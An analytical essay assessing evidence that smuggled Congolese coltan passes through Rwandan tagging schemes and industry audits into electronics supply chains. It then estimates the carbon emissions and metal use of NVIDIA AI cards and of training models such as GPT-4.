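Illegal sales rarely leave an accurate invoice, so the only direct evidence is often the word of somebody who took part. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 70 people, including smugglers. A smuggler can tell an investigator which company bought his ore, but he may be lying, and readers can't question him. The endnotes give each interview a code, which helps readers judge how many separate witnesses there are. They cite the same interview for a trader's statement and for a statement by an exporter's employee, so these two apparent witnesses may be one person.

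The UN Group of Experts also relies on interviews, but its findings are stronger than a campaign group's because it has a Security Council mandate and asks for at least three independent sources when it has no documents or first-hand observation.

Customs records list the sender, buyer, weight and date of a shipment. They reliably show that two companies traded, but not where the ore came from, because smuggled coltan travels with Rwandan papers. Comparing export and import totals can point to undeclared trade. Rwanda's central bank recorded exports of 2,743 tonnes of coltan in 2025. ITSCI (2026), which runs the main tagging scheme in Rwanda, puts other countries' imports from Rwanda at 3,264 tonnes. The extra 521 tonnes may have left Rwanda undeclared, though late shipments and mismatched customs codes could explain some of the gap.

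Many companies traded on US exchanges publish lists of smelters, but a smelter's presence on a list shows only that a supplier named it. Cisco (2025), which makes network equipment, describes the smelters on its list as ones that "may have been used" for its products. It is also easy to read too much into audits. An auditor spends a few days looking at a site's records and procedures, so a pass is mostly evidence about those records and procedures.

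Private documents can show what someone had reason to know about a mineral's origin. Global Witness saw a laboratory report that put one coltan sample from the Rwandan trade at over 41 percent tantalum. Rwandan coltan usually contains much less, so the laboratory had grounds to doubt the sample's origin. The laboratory declined to comment. One report can't show how common such samples are.

Legal proceedings produce the most reliable evidence, because witnesses testify under oath and the other side can challenge them, but few cases reach that stage. Swiss prosecutors have been investigating a coltan trader for suspected pillage, a war crime, since 2018. Sometimes a case on another subject provides evidence. Global Witness cites the transcript of a 2021 hearing in a dispute between Rwanda and foreign investors for its statement that Rwanda publishes no production figures for individual mines.

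### How a tagging scheme works, and how smugglers beat it

Rwandan law requires exporters to trace their minerals. Until early 2025 all the major coltan exporters did this through ITSCI, which the tin and tantalum industries set up around 2010. The system has four stages:

1. At the mine, a government agent weighs each bag, seals it with a numbered tag and writes the number, weight and mine in a logbook.
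2. A trader or processor cleans the ore and puts it in new bags. An agent removes the mine tags, attaches new ones and records which old numbers went into which new bags.
3. The exporter makes up a shipment and sends a list of its tags to the smelter, often through a trading company.
4. The smelter checks the list against the bags before it processes the ore. Later, an auditor checks the smelter's paperwork.

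The number on a tag has no physical link to the rock in the bag, so a smuggler only needs a genuine tag. Four traders told Global Witness that their coltan from Rubaya had received ITSCI tags. One said the exporter attached them in Kigali, the Rwandan capital. Another said he got them at Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border. In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves, although Rwandan officials are supposed to do this. Another smuggler said he calls the Rwandan mining authorities, who bring as many tags as he needs.

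ITSCI replied that officials do not get unlimited tags. It hands them out every two weeks, according to what each mine could plausibly produce, and it has heard that other schemes' tags may be easier to obtain. Both accounts could be true. Suppose a mine yields two tonnes a month but its owner persuades the scheme that it yields five. He then gets tags for three tonnes more than he mines, and he can sell the extra tags or use them on smuggled ore. ITSCI had grounds to suspect something like this at Space Mining, an exporter it admitted in 2024. ITSCI's own assessment was that three of the company's four suppliers appeared to be supplying far more than they recorded producing.

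A chemical test would be harder to cheat. Germany's geological survey developed an "analytical fingerprint", which compares a sample's composition with that of ore from known mines. According to an expert whom Global Witness interviewed, Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use it. The government questions the method's reliability, though specialists broadly accept it. The test works only before smelting, which destroys the ore's chemical pattern.

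ITSCI's main penalty is suspension, and an exporter can get around it. In April 2025 ITSCI suspended Sunrise Metal Company, one of Rwanda's largest coltan exporters. Just as Sunrise stopped exporting, a new firm at the same address, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. The new firm worked with Better Mining, a rival scheme run by the consultancy SLR. Neither Sunrise nor Better Off replied to Global Witness.

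Global Witness also concluded that conflict coltan had probably entered Better Mining's system. In its clearest case, two traders said they sold Rubaya coltan to Space Mining in 2025. But Space Mining was working with both ITSCI and Better Mining from March to October that year, so the traders' testimony doesn't show which scheme's tags were on the bags. Better Mining denied tagging conflict coltan and asked for more detailed data. Unlike ITSCI, it doesn't publish its members' names or the risks it finds.

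ITSCI complains that its openness has made it easier to criticise, with some justification, since much of the case against it comes from incident reports it published itself. It also says it is no longer the dominant scheme in Rwanda. This is true for tin and tungsten ores, but the 2,038 tonnes of coltan it traced in 2025 were still about three-quarters of Rwanda's official coltan exports.

Nobody knows how much smuggled coltan received tags. The UN Group of Experts estimated 120 tonnes a month, which would come to about 960 tonnes between May and December 2024. ITSCI objects that its tagged exports rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already heavy before M23 took the mines, so the rise doesn't measure the total. This is a good reply, but it also means the export figures can't confirm the UN estimate.

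Global Witness makes a weaker argument from the same figures. It notes that tagged exports and total exports rose by almost the same amount between 2023 and 2024. But ITSCI tagged about 98 percent of exports in both years, so the two totals would have risen by similar amounts wherever the ore came from.

### From Rubaya to the smelters

The evidence is strongest for coltan's journey from Rubaya into Rwanda. The UN experts documented it, smugglers described it, and Global Witness's researchers saw Rwandan officials recording coltan as it arrived from Congo. The researchers found no sign that Rwanda had confiscated any in two years. Rwanda's mining board did not reply.

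Seven companies exported almost 85 percent of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, according to customs data. Global Witness says it has direct evidence that at least five of them bought coltan from Rubaya, but the strength of that evidence varies. Five traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to African Panther Resources. Four said they had sold it to Kanzamin, though one of them did so just before M23 arrived. A Kanzamin employee confirmed the purchases. Two smugglers named Philbert Trading Minerals as a buyer. The evidence on Boss Mining Solution is one trader's account and a finding by the UN experts.

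No witness describes a purchase by Sunrise, but when a researcher posed as a trader with Rubaya coltan to sell, the company offered to buy it and to help with the border crossing. This shows that Sunrise was willing to buy and suggests it had done so before. Elsewhere in the same report, Global Witness writes only that it suspects Sunrise. It therefore has evidence of purchases by four of the seven, which is still a serious finding. African Panther had denied an earlier allegation and did not answer the new one. The other four did not reply.

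Exporters mostly sell to trading companies, and customs records document these sales well. African Panther sold almost all its coltan to Traxys, a commodity trader in Luxembourg, until March 2025. Boss sold most of its coltan to Novacore, a trader in the United Arab Emirates whose owner also co-owns Boss. Kanzamin sold to Halcyon, another trader in the Emirates. The witnesses on Philbert describe sales in mid and late 2025, but the company's recorded exports ended that February, so nobody has shown where that coltan went.

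A trader that bought from one of these exporters may not have received Rubaya coltan, because the exporters also handle ore from Rwandan mines. But one witness said that African Panther mixes the two, in which case many of its shipments would contain some Rubaya coltan.

Traxys confirmed buying from African Panther but strongly denied that the coltan came from Congo. It said the minerals differed from Congolese ore, that it had traced them to particular Rwandan mines, and that its representative regularly monitored African Panther's premises. Traxys stopped buying tantalum ore from Rwanda in May 2025. Others could check whether the minerals differed from Congolese ore if Traxys published its test results.

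Halcyon confirmed buying from Kanzamin and made a similar denial. It also denied ever dealing with Boss or receiving coltan from African Panther, although Global Witness's trade data include one shipment from each. Novacore said a visit to Kigali had revealed nothing unusual and that Boss's exports met ITSCI's requirements.

ITSCI correctly objects that Global Witness has not tied any specific shipment to the financing of conflict, which is the main weakness of the investigation. But the logbooks and tag records that could tie a shipment to a mine, or clear it, belong to the schemes and their members. ITSCI refused Global Witness's request for production and transaction data on grounds of confidentiality, arguing that international guidance on mineral supply chains protects commercial information.

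The coltan leaves Africa through ports in Tanzania and Kenya, and here the origin of a shipment often becomes a guess. Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan, and it alleges that at least four of them probably processed ore from Rubaya:

| Smelter | Alleged source | Global Witness's wording | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiujiang Tanbre, China | African Panther, through Traxys | "has sourced conflict coltan" | Denied it |
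| Ningxia Orient, China | Sunrise | "has sourced conflict coltan" | Denied it |
| Jiujiang Jinxin, China | Boss, through Novacore; Sunrise | "may have sourced conflict coltan" | Denied it |
| Ulba, Kazakhstan | East Rise, a Hong Kong trader | "has processed coltan from" East Rise | Confirmed the purchases, denied any link to conflict |

Global Witness's wording is firmer than its evidence in places. It describes Traxys's 2024 shipments to Jiujiang Tanbre as "possibly bought in Rwanda" in one chapter and as conflict coltan in a later one. Its case against Ningxia Orient depends on Sunrise, and the only evidence about Sunrise is the undercover offer. In Ulba's case, the US government sanctioned East Rise in August 2025 for trading conflict minerals, but Ulba says it stopped buying from the region in May 2024, within weeks of M23's capture of Rubaya. Other armed groups had raided the mines in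 2023.

### Eight smelters, eight passed audits

The main check on smelters is an audit run by the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body. All eight smelters passed in 2024 and 2025, and seven of the audits covered at least part of the period after M23 took Rubaya. The pass for Taniobis, in Thailand, is unsurprising because it had stopped buying from Congo and Rwanda at the end of 2023. The audit reports on two Chinese smelters, Jiujiang Jinxin and Ximei Resources, are harder to excuse. They indicate that neither plant bought from high-risk areas, but trade data record purchases of Rwandan coltan by both.

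These audits have a structural weakness. An auditor is supposed to review whether a mine could have produced the ore that a smelter bought from it. Suppose a mine can produce P tonnes a year, and smelter i buys qᵢ tonnes under the mine's name. Each auditor can check that

qᵢ ≤ P

but laundering appears only in the total, when

Σ qᵢ > P

A mine that can produce 10 tonnes might sell 8 tonnes to each of three smelters. Each smelter's auditor sees only 8 tonnes, which the mine could have produced, but at least 14 of the 24 tonnes came from somewhere else. Global Witness found that smelters and auditors usually don't know who else buys from the same mine, or how much. The tagging scheme ITSCI could add up the sales under its own tags, but it would miss any that the mine made through another scheme.

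RMI's audit standard, as quoted by ITSCI, contains a disclaimer that the process does not "determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free". The disclaimer is more accurate than RMI's statement to Global Witness, which called it unfounded to say that the audits can't ensure smelters are conflict-free.

RMI's other, better objection is that ore can spend a long time in storage, more than a year in at least one case, so auditors might not review a 2024 or 2025 shipment until 2026. This could explain some of the passes, but RMI would not say which shipment it meant, so outsiders can't judge how many. The European Union recognised the audits in 2025, so importers can cite them as evidence that they have met their legal duty to check their suppliers.

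### From the smelter to the brand

To trace tantalum beyond the smelter, Global Witness relies largely on geography. About five companies dominate the market for tantalum capacitors, and several have plants in the United States, El Salvador and Israel. Customs data show which Chinese province exported the tantalum. From this, Global Witness infers that tantalum from Ningxia came from the smelter Ningxia Orient and tantalum from Guangdong came from Ximei. Most of the Chinese tantalum sold to the United States came from Ningxia, as did the tantalum that went to Israel, where the capacitor maker Vishay has a large plant.

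The best evidence at this stage is shipments from Ningxia Orient to subsidiaries of Samsung and Panasonic in the Philippines. Samsung said it had reviewed the matter and had no concerns, citing the smelter's RMI audit, which is itself in dispute. Panasonic did not reply.

The best upstream and downstream evidence concerns different supply chains. Upstream, it concerns African Panther, Traxys and Jiujiang Tanbre, but Tanbre is in Jiangxi province, which sent only smaller quantities of tantalum to the United States. Downstream, it concerns Ningxia Orient, whose alleged link to Rubaya runs through Sunrise and is weaker. Tanbre may well sell to Chinese capacitor makers, but domestic sales leave no customs record.

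Global Witness connects the brands to the smelters through the brands' own filings, in which Amazon, Microsoft, Vodafone, Toyota, Sony, NVIDIA, Honda, LG Display and Ericsson each reported at least one of the smelters in question. The investigation's summary says only that conflict coltan "may have found its way" to global brands, but a later page says, without the "may", that it ends up in phones, laptops and cars. The Northern Miner's *Conflict coltan from Congo linked to Sony, Microsoft, Nvidia supply chains* reports that the mineral "has entered" supply chains that serve major technology companies and is likely to have reached those of the named brands. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think that somebody had found Rubaya tantalum in a product.

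Some of this coltan very likely ends up in consumer goods, because Rubaya is a major source of tantalum and most tantalum goes into capacitors. Smelters mix material from different sources, so it is quite plausible that a given device contains tantalum from Rubaya, but impossible to prove. A capacitor with ten milligrams of tantalum contains about 3 × 10¹⁹ tantalum atoms. If only a billionth of a well-mixed batch came from Rubaya, the capacitor would still contain some 30 billion atoms from there, and no test could pick them out. It is therefore more informative to ask whether buying a device helped to pay for coltan from Rubaya than whether the device contains traces of Rubaya tantalum.

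#### Which brands answered

Sony and Toyota told Global Witness that they expect suppliers to follow their sourcing policies. Apple, which had already told its suppliers to stop buying from Congo and Rwanda, did not explain how it could avoid ore from those countries when smelters mix ores from different places. Ericsson told the group that the smelters had passed their audits and that it would review the cases. In a later statement, Ericsson (2026) said it took the allegations seriously and was working with suppliers and RMI.

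Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Vodafone and LG Display did not answer Global Witness. The Business and Human Rights Centre then wrote to companies itself and recorded the responses in *DRC/Rwanda*. Amazon (2026) replied that it generally doesn't buy from mines or smelters but was asking suppliers connected with the named smelters for further checks. Microsoft, Honda and LG Display did not reply, and the centre's page lists no answer from NVIDIA or Vodafone.

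### What NVIDIA can and cannot say

NVIDIA's conflict minerals report for 2024 covers the months when M23 took Rubaya. All eight smelters in Global Witness's investigation are on NVIDIA's list of 36 tantalum smelters. The company concludes that some of the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in its products came from Congo or its neighbours. It also gives the audit status of the 246 smelters and refiners that its suppliers named. Of these, 211 had passed, three were under audit and five had passed in 2024 but lost that status early in 2025.

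RMI had classed the other 27 as closed, temporarily idle or not smelters. At least some of those entries must be out of date or wrong, so the list only loosely matches the sources of the metal in the products.

NVIDIA cannot say where all its minerals came from or match a smelter to a product. Its country-of-origin information comes from RMI, so a mistake in an audit can pass into the filing. If the audits of Jiujiang Jinxin and Ximei wrongly found no high-risk sourcing, NVIDIA's count of 39 plants that take ore from the region is probably too low.

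NVIDIA also describes the audits as a way to establish where smelters' ore comes from and whether it is conflict-free, which is more than RMI's own standard guarantees. The problem extends beyond NVIDIA, since AMD also relies on RMI's audits in its filing for 2025.

These filings are still valuable, but companies can stop including the smelter lists that make them useful. Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Ford and Cisco included the lists in their US filings for 2023 but not for 2024, although Cisco still publishes one on its website. Global Witness could therefore connect Apple only to Ulba, and only through the 2023 list. NVIDIA kept listing its smelters, which made it easier to name and gives other companies a reason to publish less.

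### Why factory audits miss coerced labour and long hours

A factory is easy to connect to a brand because it has an address, a payroll and a customer whose logo is on the product. NVIDIA's human rights policy, as quoted in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025), commits the company to monitoring suppliers through the Responsible Business Alliance's audits and working with them to correct problems. Such audits are reasonably good at finding visible problems like a blocked fire exit, but coercion and overtime are much easier to hide.

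Auditors check working hours by comparing time records with payslips. A manager who knows the date of the visit can prepare a second set of records, or have workers clock out and return to the line. Agency workers may not appear on the factory's payroll, even where they are the majority, as at Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant. An auditor who checks only the Alliance's 60-hour limit will also pass factories that break Chinese law.

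Investigators can uncover long working hours. In 2012 the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group that Apple had joined, surveyed more than 35,000 workers at three Foxconn plants. It found that hours at all three exceeded both its own standard and Chinese law during peak production. A survey of that size is hard to rig, but it costs far more than a normal audit.

Coercion often leaves no evidence on site for an auditor to find. A migrant in debt bondage may have a proper contract and correct payslips, because he owes the money to a lender at home. If the company holds his passport in its safe, a form he signed asking it to do so makes this look like a service. He has reason to keep quiet, because if the factory loses its customer, he loses the wages that repay the loan. Student interns who need a certificate and Uyghur workers who fear the police also have reason to tell an auditor that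 all is well. In 2020 several auditing firms, including Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD, stopped offering labour audits in Xinjiang. Auditors can visit factories elsewhere in China that employ Uyghurs, but the Uyghurs working there still fear the authorities.

Auditors' incentives make factory audits less reliable. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories in many countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when they had inspected the same factory before, and when the team was all male or had less training. The study can't show how many violations each team missed, but who pays for an audit should not affect how many it reports.

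Verité found debt bondage in Malaysia's electronics factories by asking workers what they had paid recruiters, how much they had borrowed and what would happen if they left. An auditor could ask the same questions, but only workers who feel safe will answer them truthfully.

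## How much harm belongs to one chip, one AI model or the AI industry?

Making one of NVIDIA's AI cards causes emissions equal to about 125 to 225 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as running the card on American electricity for four or five weeks. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used up the working life of between 1,200 and 8,800 cards, which would contain 1.6 to 12 tonnes of copper. AI cards use a tiny share of the world's copper, tin and cobalt, but AI companies buy most of the output of two steps in chip-making. Nobody can give a comparable figure for injuries and violence, because AI's share of them depends on the rule for dividing them up and the standard method leaves them out.

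### How a life cycle assessment works

Researchers usually estimate how much damage one product does with life cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up environmental impacts from mining to disposal. Two international standards, ISO 14040 and ISO 14044, set out the procedure but leave the analyst four choices that largely determine the result.

The answer depends partly on the functional unit, the product or service whose impacts the analyst counts, such as one card, an hour of computing or the training of a whole model. It also depends on the boundary, which sets the stages of the product's life that the study includes. NVIDIA's cradle-to-gate studies stop at final assembly, while a cradle-to-grave study also covers transport, use and disposal.

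The analyst also picks the impact categories, such as climate change, water use or human toxicity. Within each category, a conversion factor turns every substance into a common unit:

I = Σⱼ mⱼfⱼ

Here mⱼ is the mass of substance j that the product releases or uses up, and fⱼ is the damage per kilogram. For climate change, the unit of damage is a kilogram of carbon dioxide. A gram of nitrogen trifluoride, the chamber-cleaning gas, counts as about 17 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

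The remaining choice is the allocation rule, which divides a shared impact among the products or users that share it. A card may train many models before it fails. A common rule charges each model for the hours it occupied the card:

I(model) = I(card) × H / (L × u)

H is the number of hours the model needed, L is the card's life in hours, and u is the fraction of that life the card is in use. If a card is idle half the time, each hour of use accounts for twice as much harm as it would if the card were always in use.

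### Taking apart an A100

Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, applied this method to NVIDIA's A100, the most widely used card for training AI from its release in 2020 until late 2023. Earlier studies had mostly used data on other equipment. Falk's team took a card apart and weighed the pieces. They dissolved the packaging of some chips in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, and ground up most of the other parts for chemical analysis.

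They then calculated 16 kinds of environmental impact from training two language models, BLOOM in France and GPT-4 in Iowa. BLOOM is openly documented, but OpenAI has never published the details of GPT-4's training run, so the 57 million GPU hours used in the calculation come from unofficial sources.

For GPT-4, running the cards caused 96.8 percent of the climate impact, but manufacturing caused 94.5 percent of the cancer-related toxicity and 71 percent of the depletion of minerals and metals. BLOOM ran on French electricity, most of it nuclear, and running the cards caused a smaller share of its climate impact, 87 percent.

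About 91 percent of the cancer-related toxicity of making the card comes from its heatsink, a 1.3-kilogram block of nearly pure copper that carries heat away from the chip. Most of that damage happens where companies mine and refine copper, not in chip factories. The category estimates illness from pollution among the general public, so it doesn't cover what a wafer operator breathes at work.

It is also a rough estimate. The scientists who developed USEtox, the model behind these toxicity categories, put the uncertainty in its human-health factors at between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For disposal, Falk and colleagues could model only legal recycling, so the estimate leaves out the cable burning and acid baths of informal workshops.

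Percentages don't measure how large the damage is, so to compare categories the team divided each impact by an estimate of what the planet can absorb per person per year. Training GPT-4 used up the yearly climate allowance of 11,522 people and the yearly cancer-toxicity allowance of 708. By this measure, the electricity did more damage than the manufacturing, even though manufacturing accounts for most of the toxicity.

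### Why another team put manufacturing at 20 percent

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, studied the same training run. They assumed the same card and 57 million hours but estimated embodied carbon at 20 percent of the total, compared with about 3 percent in Falk's study.

The estimates differ mostly because the teams counted different things as hardware. An A100 running nonstop for three years provides about 26,000 hours, so GPT-4's 57 million hours use up about 2,170 cards. Falk's team put manufacturing, shipping and disposal at 141 kilograms of carbon dioxide per card, or about 300 tonnes in total. Morand's team estimated 3,300 tonnes, 11 times as much.

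The estimate covers the whole server, modelled as four cards, two ordinary processors and 512 gigabytes of memory. It also assumes, based on information from Meta, that servers do useful work for only half of a three-year life, which doubles the amount of hardware attributed to each useful hour. The total is about three tonnes per server, or 760 kilograms for each card and its share of the machine.

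Morand's calculation also includes more electricity than Falk's, because it covers processors and cooling as well. It puts the whole run at about 15,000 tonnes, while Falk's results imply between 9,000 and 10,000. Other estimates differ even more. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), a review of computing's footprint, cites one of 3,088 tonnes, which assumes about a quarter as much electricity as Morand's.

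Morand's team was right to include the server, since a card can't train anything without one. But the team's assumption that the servers are busy half the time seems low for a cluster reserved for training. If they were busy 90 percent of the time, the embodied carbon would fall to about 1,800 tonnes, or 13 percent of the total. Hardware's true share for GPT-4 is therefore probably between Falk's 3 percent and Morand's 20 percent. Across the 234 models that Morand's team assessed, the share ran from 12 to 58 percent, with a median of 23. The share tends to be highest in countries with clean electricity, where running the machines adds little carbon.

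All these estimates cover only the final training run. Developers first train many smaller models to settle the design, and some runs fail. Morand's team cites research finding that this development work can account for at least half of the total footprint. GPT-4's successors have probably used far more computing, but their makers publish too little for outsiders to repeat the calculation.

### The carbon cost of making a year's cards

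Two estimates for manufacturing the A100 agree closely. Falk's team put it at 127.6 kilograms, and Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, put it at 123. The estimates are not fully independent, because Morand's model takes some of its inputs from a French government study of the same card, and two of that study's authors were also on Falk's team.

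For the H100, the A100's successor, the estimates differ:

| Part of the H100 | NVIDIA | Morand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 68 kg | 176 kg |
| Processor | 42 kg | 16 kg |
| Everything else | 53 kg | 33 kg |
| Total | 164 kg | 225 kg |

NVIDIA's figure is an eighth of the 1,312 kilograms it reports for a board that holds eight cards. The totals look similar only because the differences partly cancel out. Morand and colleagues assumed that the memory chips had the average storage density of 2015 to 2021, which probably overstates the memory's footprint. For the processor, they used data from an older and simpler manufacturing process, which probably understates its footprint. NVIDIA had better data from its suppliers but hasn't published enough of its method for anyone to check the result, so neither figure deserves much more trust than the other.

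Google's study *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider et al., 2025) used internal data to estimate the emissions of five versions of the company's AI accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), from raw materials to disposal. Running the machines caused more than 70 percent of their lifetime emissions. Emissions per calculation fell to a third between an early version and the latest one studied. The study covers only greenhouse gases. As with NVIDIA's boards, total emissions can still rise if use grows faster than efficiency.

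Morand's team estimated the footprint of a whole industry by multiplying the carbon emitted in making each card by the number sold. NVIDIA sold roughly three million AI cards between October 2023 and September 2024, and making them caused about 698,000 tonnes of emissions, with a range from 430,000 to 1.07 million. The team compared this to the yearly allowance of 708,000 people, about the population of Copenhagen, in a world that stays within its climate limits. The average person currently causes 4.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about five times that allowance, so the cards match the actual yearly emissions of about 150,000 people.

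At 4.7 tonnes each, eight billion people emit about 38 billion tonnes a year. Making NVIDIA's cards accounts for 0.002 percent of that. Including the rest of each server, at Morand's high figure of 760 kilograms per card, would raise the share to 0.006 percent. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) puts the footprint of AI systems in 2025 at 33 to 80 million tonnes, so making the cards is a small part of AI's carbon footprint.

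AI's part is growing, though. NVIDIA sold about 200,000 AI cards in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million in every quarter of 2025. Morand's team had to end its analysis in 2024 because NVIDIA hadn't disclosed the size of the chips in its newer cards.

### How many cards does a model use up?

Carbon is a poor guide to the damage that mining does, so Falk has also counted metal. In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) calculated how many A100 cards a training run wears out and multiplied that by the metal in one card. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, is a convenient example because its size is public.

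Training it took about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Reading a token takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about twice as much again. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens:

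6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion per second, or about 2.95 × 10²² in three years, so the training would use up about 11 cards at full speed. Real training never reaches full speed, because cards spend time waiting for data and for each other. OpenAI managed about 20 percent with GPT-3, which raises the number to 53 cards. Each card contains 1,374 grams of copper, 20 grams of tin and 0.017 grams of cobalt, so GPT-3 used up about 73 kilograms of copper (an electric car contains about 80), a kilogram of tin and less than a gram of cobalt.

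The example is partly hypothetical, because Falk and colleagues give these figures under the name GPT-3.5, a later model whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the A100's predecessor. But the method works for any model with a known size. The developers of Tucano 2, a family of small Portuguese language models, used it in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) and found that ten training runs had used up 0.3 kilograms of copper, less than a quarter of the amount in one card.

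#### The range for GPT-4

GPT-4 is harder to assess because OpenAI has not disclosed its design. Falk's team assumed that training it took 1.73 × 10²⁵ operations. In their 2025 preprint, they estimated that this would take 1,174 cards if each lasts three years and runs at 50 percent of its maximum speed, or 8,800 if each lasts one year and runs at 20 percent. The published version, *From computation to environmental cost* (2026), gives a range of 1,760 to 8,800. The new lower figure equals the preprint's result for cards that last two years at 50 percent, so the team probably dropped the three-year case from its headline range.

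These numbers measure wear on the cards. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 cards at once for around three months, after which they were free for other work.

Raising efficiency from 20 to 60 percent and extending the cards' life from one year to three would together save 89 percent of the cards, although the preprint's abstract puts the saving at up to 93 percent. According to the abstract, each change alone saves 67 percent, so the two together leave a ninth of the cards. The 93 percent comes from a different case later in the paper, in which cards last five years and GPT-4 needs only 587 of them. The paper also states that cards under heavy use rarely last more than three years, so 89 percent is the better upper limit.

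The preprint also reports that training GPT-4 involved up to seven tonnes of toxic elements. Almost 99 percent of that weight is copper. Falk's team classed copper as toxic because mining and refining it can poison people and rivers. That is true, but a reader could easily take the figure to mean seven tonnes of substances like lead and arsenic. The figure also assumes a middle case of 5,029 cards, and the highest case would give about 12 tonnes.

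#### What the count omits

The calculation covers only the card, not the server, network, storage or cooling. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate of about a kilogram of copper in a standard server, and the cabling and power equipment of a data centre add much more. The calculation also leaves out metal lost in manufacturing and the rock that miners dig up. Producing a tonne of copper takes more than a hundred tonnes of ore, so even the 73 kilograms for GPT-3 required more than seven tonnes of ore.

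It also excludes idle cards, failed runs and inference, the everyday work of answering users. A popular model may use far more card hours for inference than for training. Those hours belong to the model as much as the training hours do, but only the company that runs it knows how many there were. The published figures are therefore best read as a minimum for each model.

#### Does keeping cards longer help?

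If a card lasts four years instead of two, the same work needs half as many cards, which saves metal and reduces the harm from mining it. Running cards at full load also spreads their impact over more work, but *More than Carbon* warns that the heat may make them fail sooner.

The answer is less obvious for carbon, because newer cards do the same work with less electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which causes about 2,300 kilograms of emissions a year at the American grid average that Morand's team used. A replacement that used a fifth less electricity for the same work would save about 460 kilograms a year and offset the emissions from its own manufacture in about six months, or about two years in France. An operator who considers only carbon may therefore be right to replace cards early, but doing so will cause more mining.

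### Computing's share of each metal

If all three million cards sold that year contained the same amounts of the same materials as an A100, they accounted for a very small share of world mining. The comparison below uses the US Geological Survey's estimates of mine output in 2024.

| Metal | In a year's NVIDIA AI cards | World mine output | Cards' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4,100 tonnes | 23 million tonnes | 0.02% |
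| Tin | 61 tonnes | 300,000 tonnes | 0.02% |
| Cobalt | 50 kilograms | 290,000 tonnes | 0.00002% |

Child labour in Congo's cobalt mines is connected much more closely to phones and laptops, through their batteries, than to AI, although writers on AI often make the connection. According to the Cobalt Institute, an industry body, phones and computers used about a quarter of the world's cobalt in 2021, and electric cars used a third. The cars' share has grown since. Some backup batteries in data centres also contain cobalt, but the cards themselves have almost none.

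Computing as a whole uses more of the other metals than AI cards alone do. About half of all tin goes into solder, but some of that solder goes into cars, appliances and solar panels. BHP, a mining company with an interest in high forecasts, estimated in 2024 that data centres of all kinds used about half a million tonnes of copper a year, which is less than 2 percent of world demand. BHP expected the amount to grow sixfold by 2050.

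Tantalum is the hardest to judge. Falk's team treated its samples with an acid mixture meant to reveal tantalum among other elements, but it isn't among the 32 they list. Perhaps the A100 contains too little to measure, or the treatment didn't dissolve it, since tantalum resists most acids. Tantalum capacitors may also sit elsewhere in the server. If each card and its share of the server held one gram, a year's cards would use three tonnes, or 0.14 percent of the roughly 2,100 tonnes mined worldwide each year. At ten grams, they would use 1.4 percent.

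Electronics as a whole uses much more tantalum, because capacitors are the largest single use of the metal. AI's share is probably rising. KEMET, a leading maker of tantalum capacitors, raised some of its prices in 2025, and trade reports attributed this to demand from AI servers.

AI accounts for a tiny share of the digging at a copper mine but a far larger share of production in chip factories. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, cites an estimate that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and about 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip. They took only about 12 percent of its advanced processor chips. A worker injured on an advanced packaging line was therefore very probably working on AI hardware.

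### Three ways to divide the same harm

An industry that uses a small share of a metal isn't necessarily responsible for only a small share of the harm from mining it. Suppose a smelter sells 100 tonnes of tantalum a year. Forty tonnes are fine capacitor powder, which costs twice as much per tonne as the rest. Makers of AI hardware buy 12 tonnes of the powder. The smelter gets 20 tonnes from hand-dug mines, where 90 people are injured each year, and 80 tonnes from an industrial mine, where 10 are injured. How many of the 100 injuries belong to AI?

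Dividing the harm by mass assigns AI 12 percent, because AI took 12 of the 100 tonnes. Dividing it by value assigns AI 17 percent, because those 12 tonnes earned 17 percent of the smelter's income. Some analysts prefer value because income keeps a mine open.

Dividing by added demand means asking how many injuries would not have happened if AI had bought nothing. Fewer sales would lower the price, so other buyers would take some of the metal and mines would produce less. The fall in mining is roughly

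ΔQ = q × s / (s + d)

where q is the amount AI bought, s is how strongly mines respond to the price, and d is how strongly other buyers do. If the two respond equally, mining falls by half of AI's purchase, or 6 tonnes. If the hand-dug mines make the whole cut, 27 injuries are avoided. If the industrial mine makes it, fewer than one is.

| Rule | Injuries that belong to AI |
|---|---|
| Mass | 12 |
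| Value | 17 |
| Added demand, if hand-dug mines cut back | 27 |
| Added demand, if the industrial mine cuts back | Fewer than 1 |

None of these answers is a mistake. Dividing the present harm by mass or value shows how it is spread over present buyers (practitioners call this "attributional"), while counting added demand shows what a buyer's decision changes ("consequential"). Falk's team chose an attributional study, partly because it is easier for outsiders to follow.

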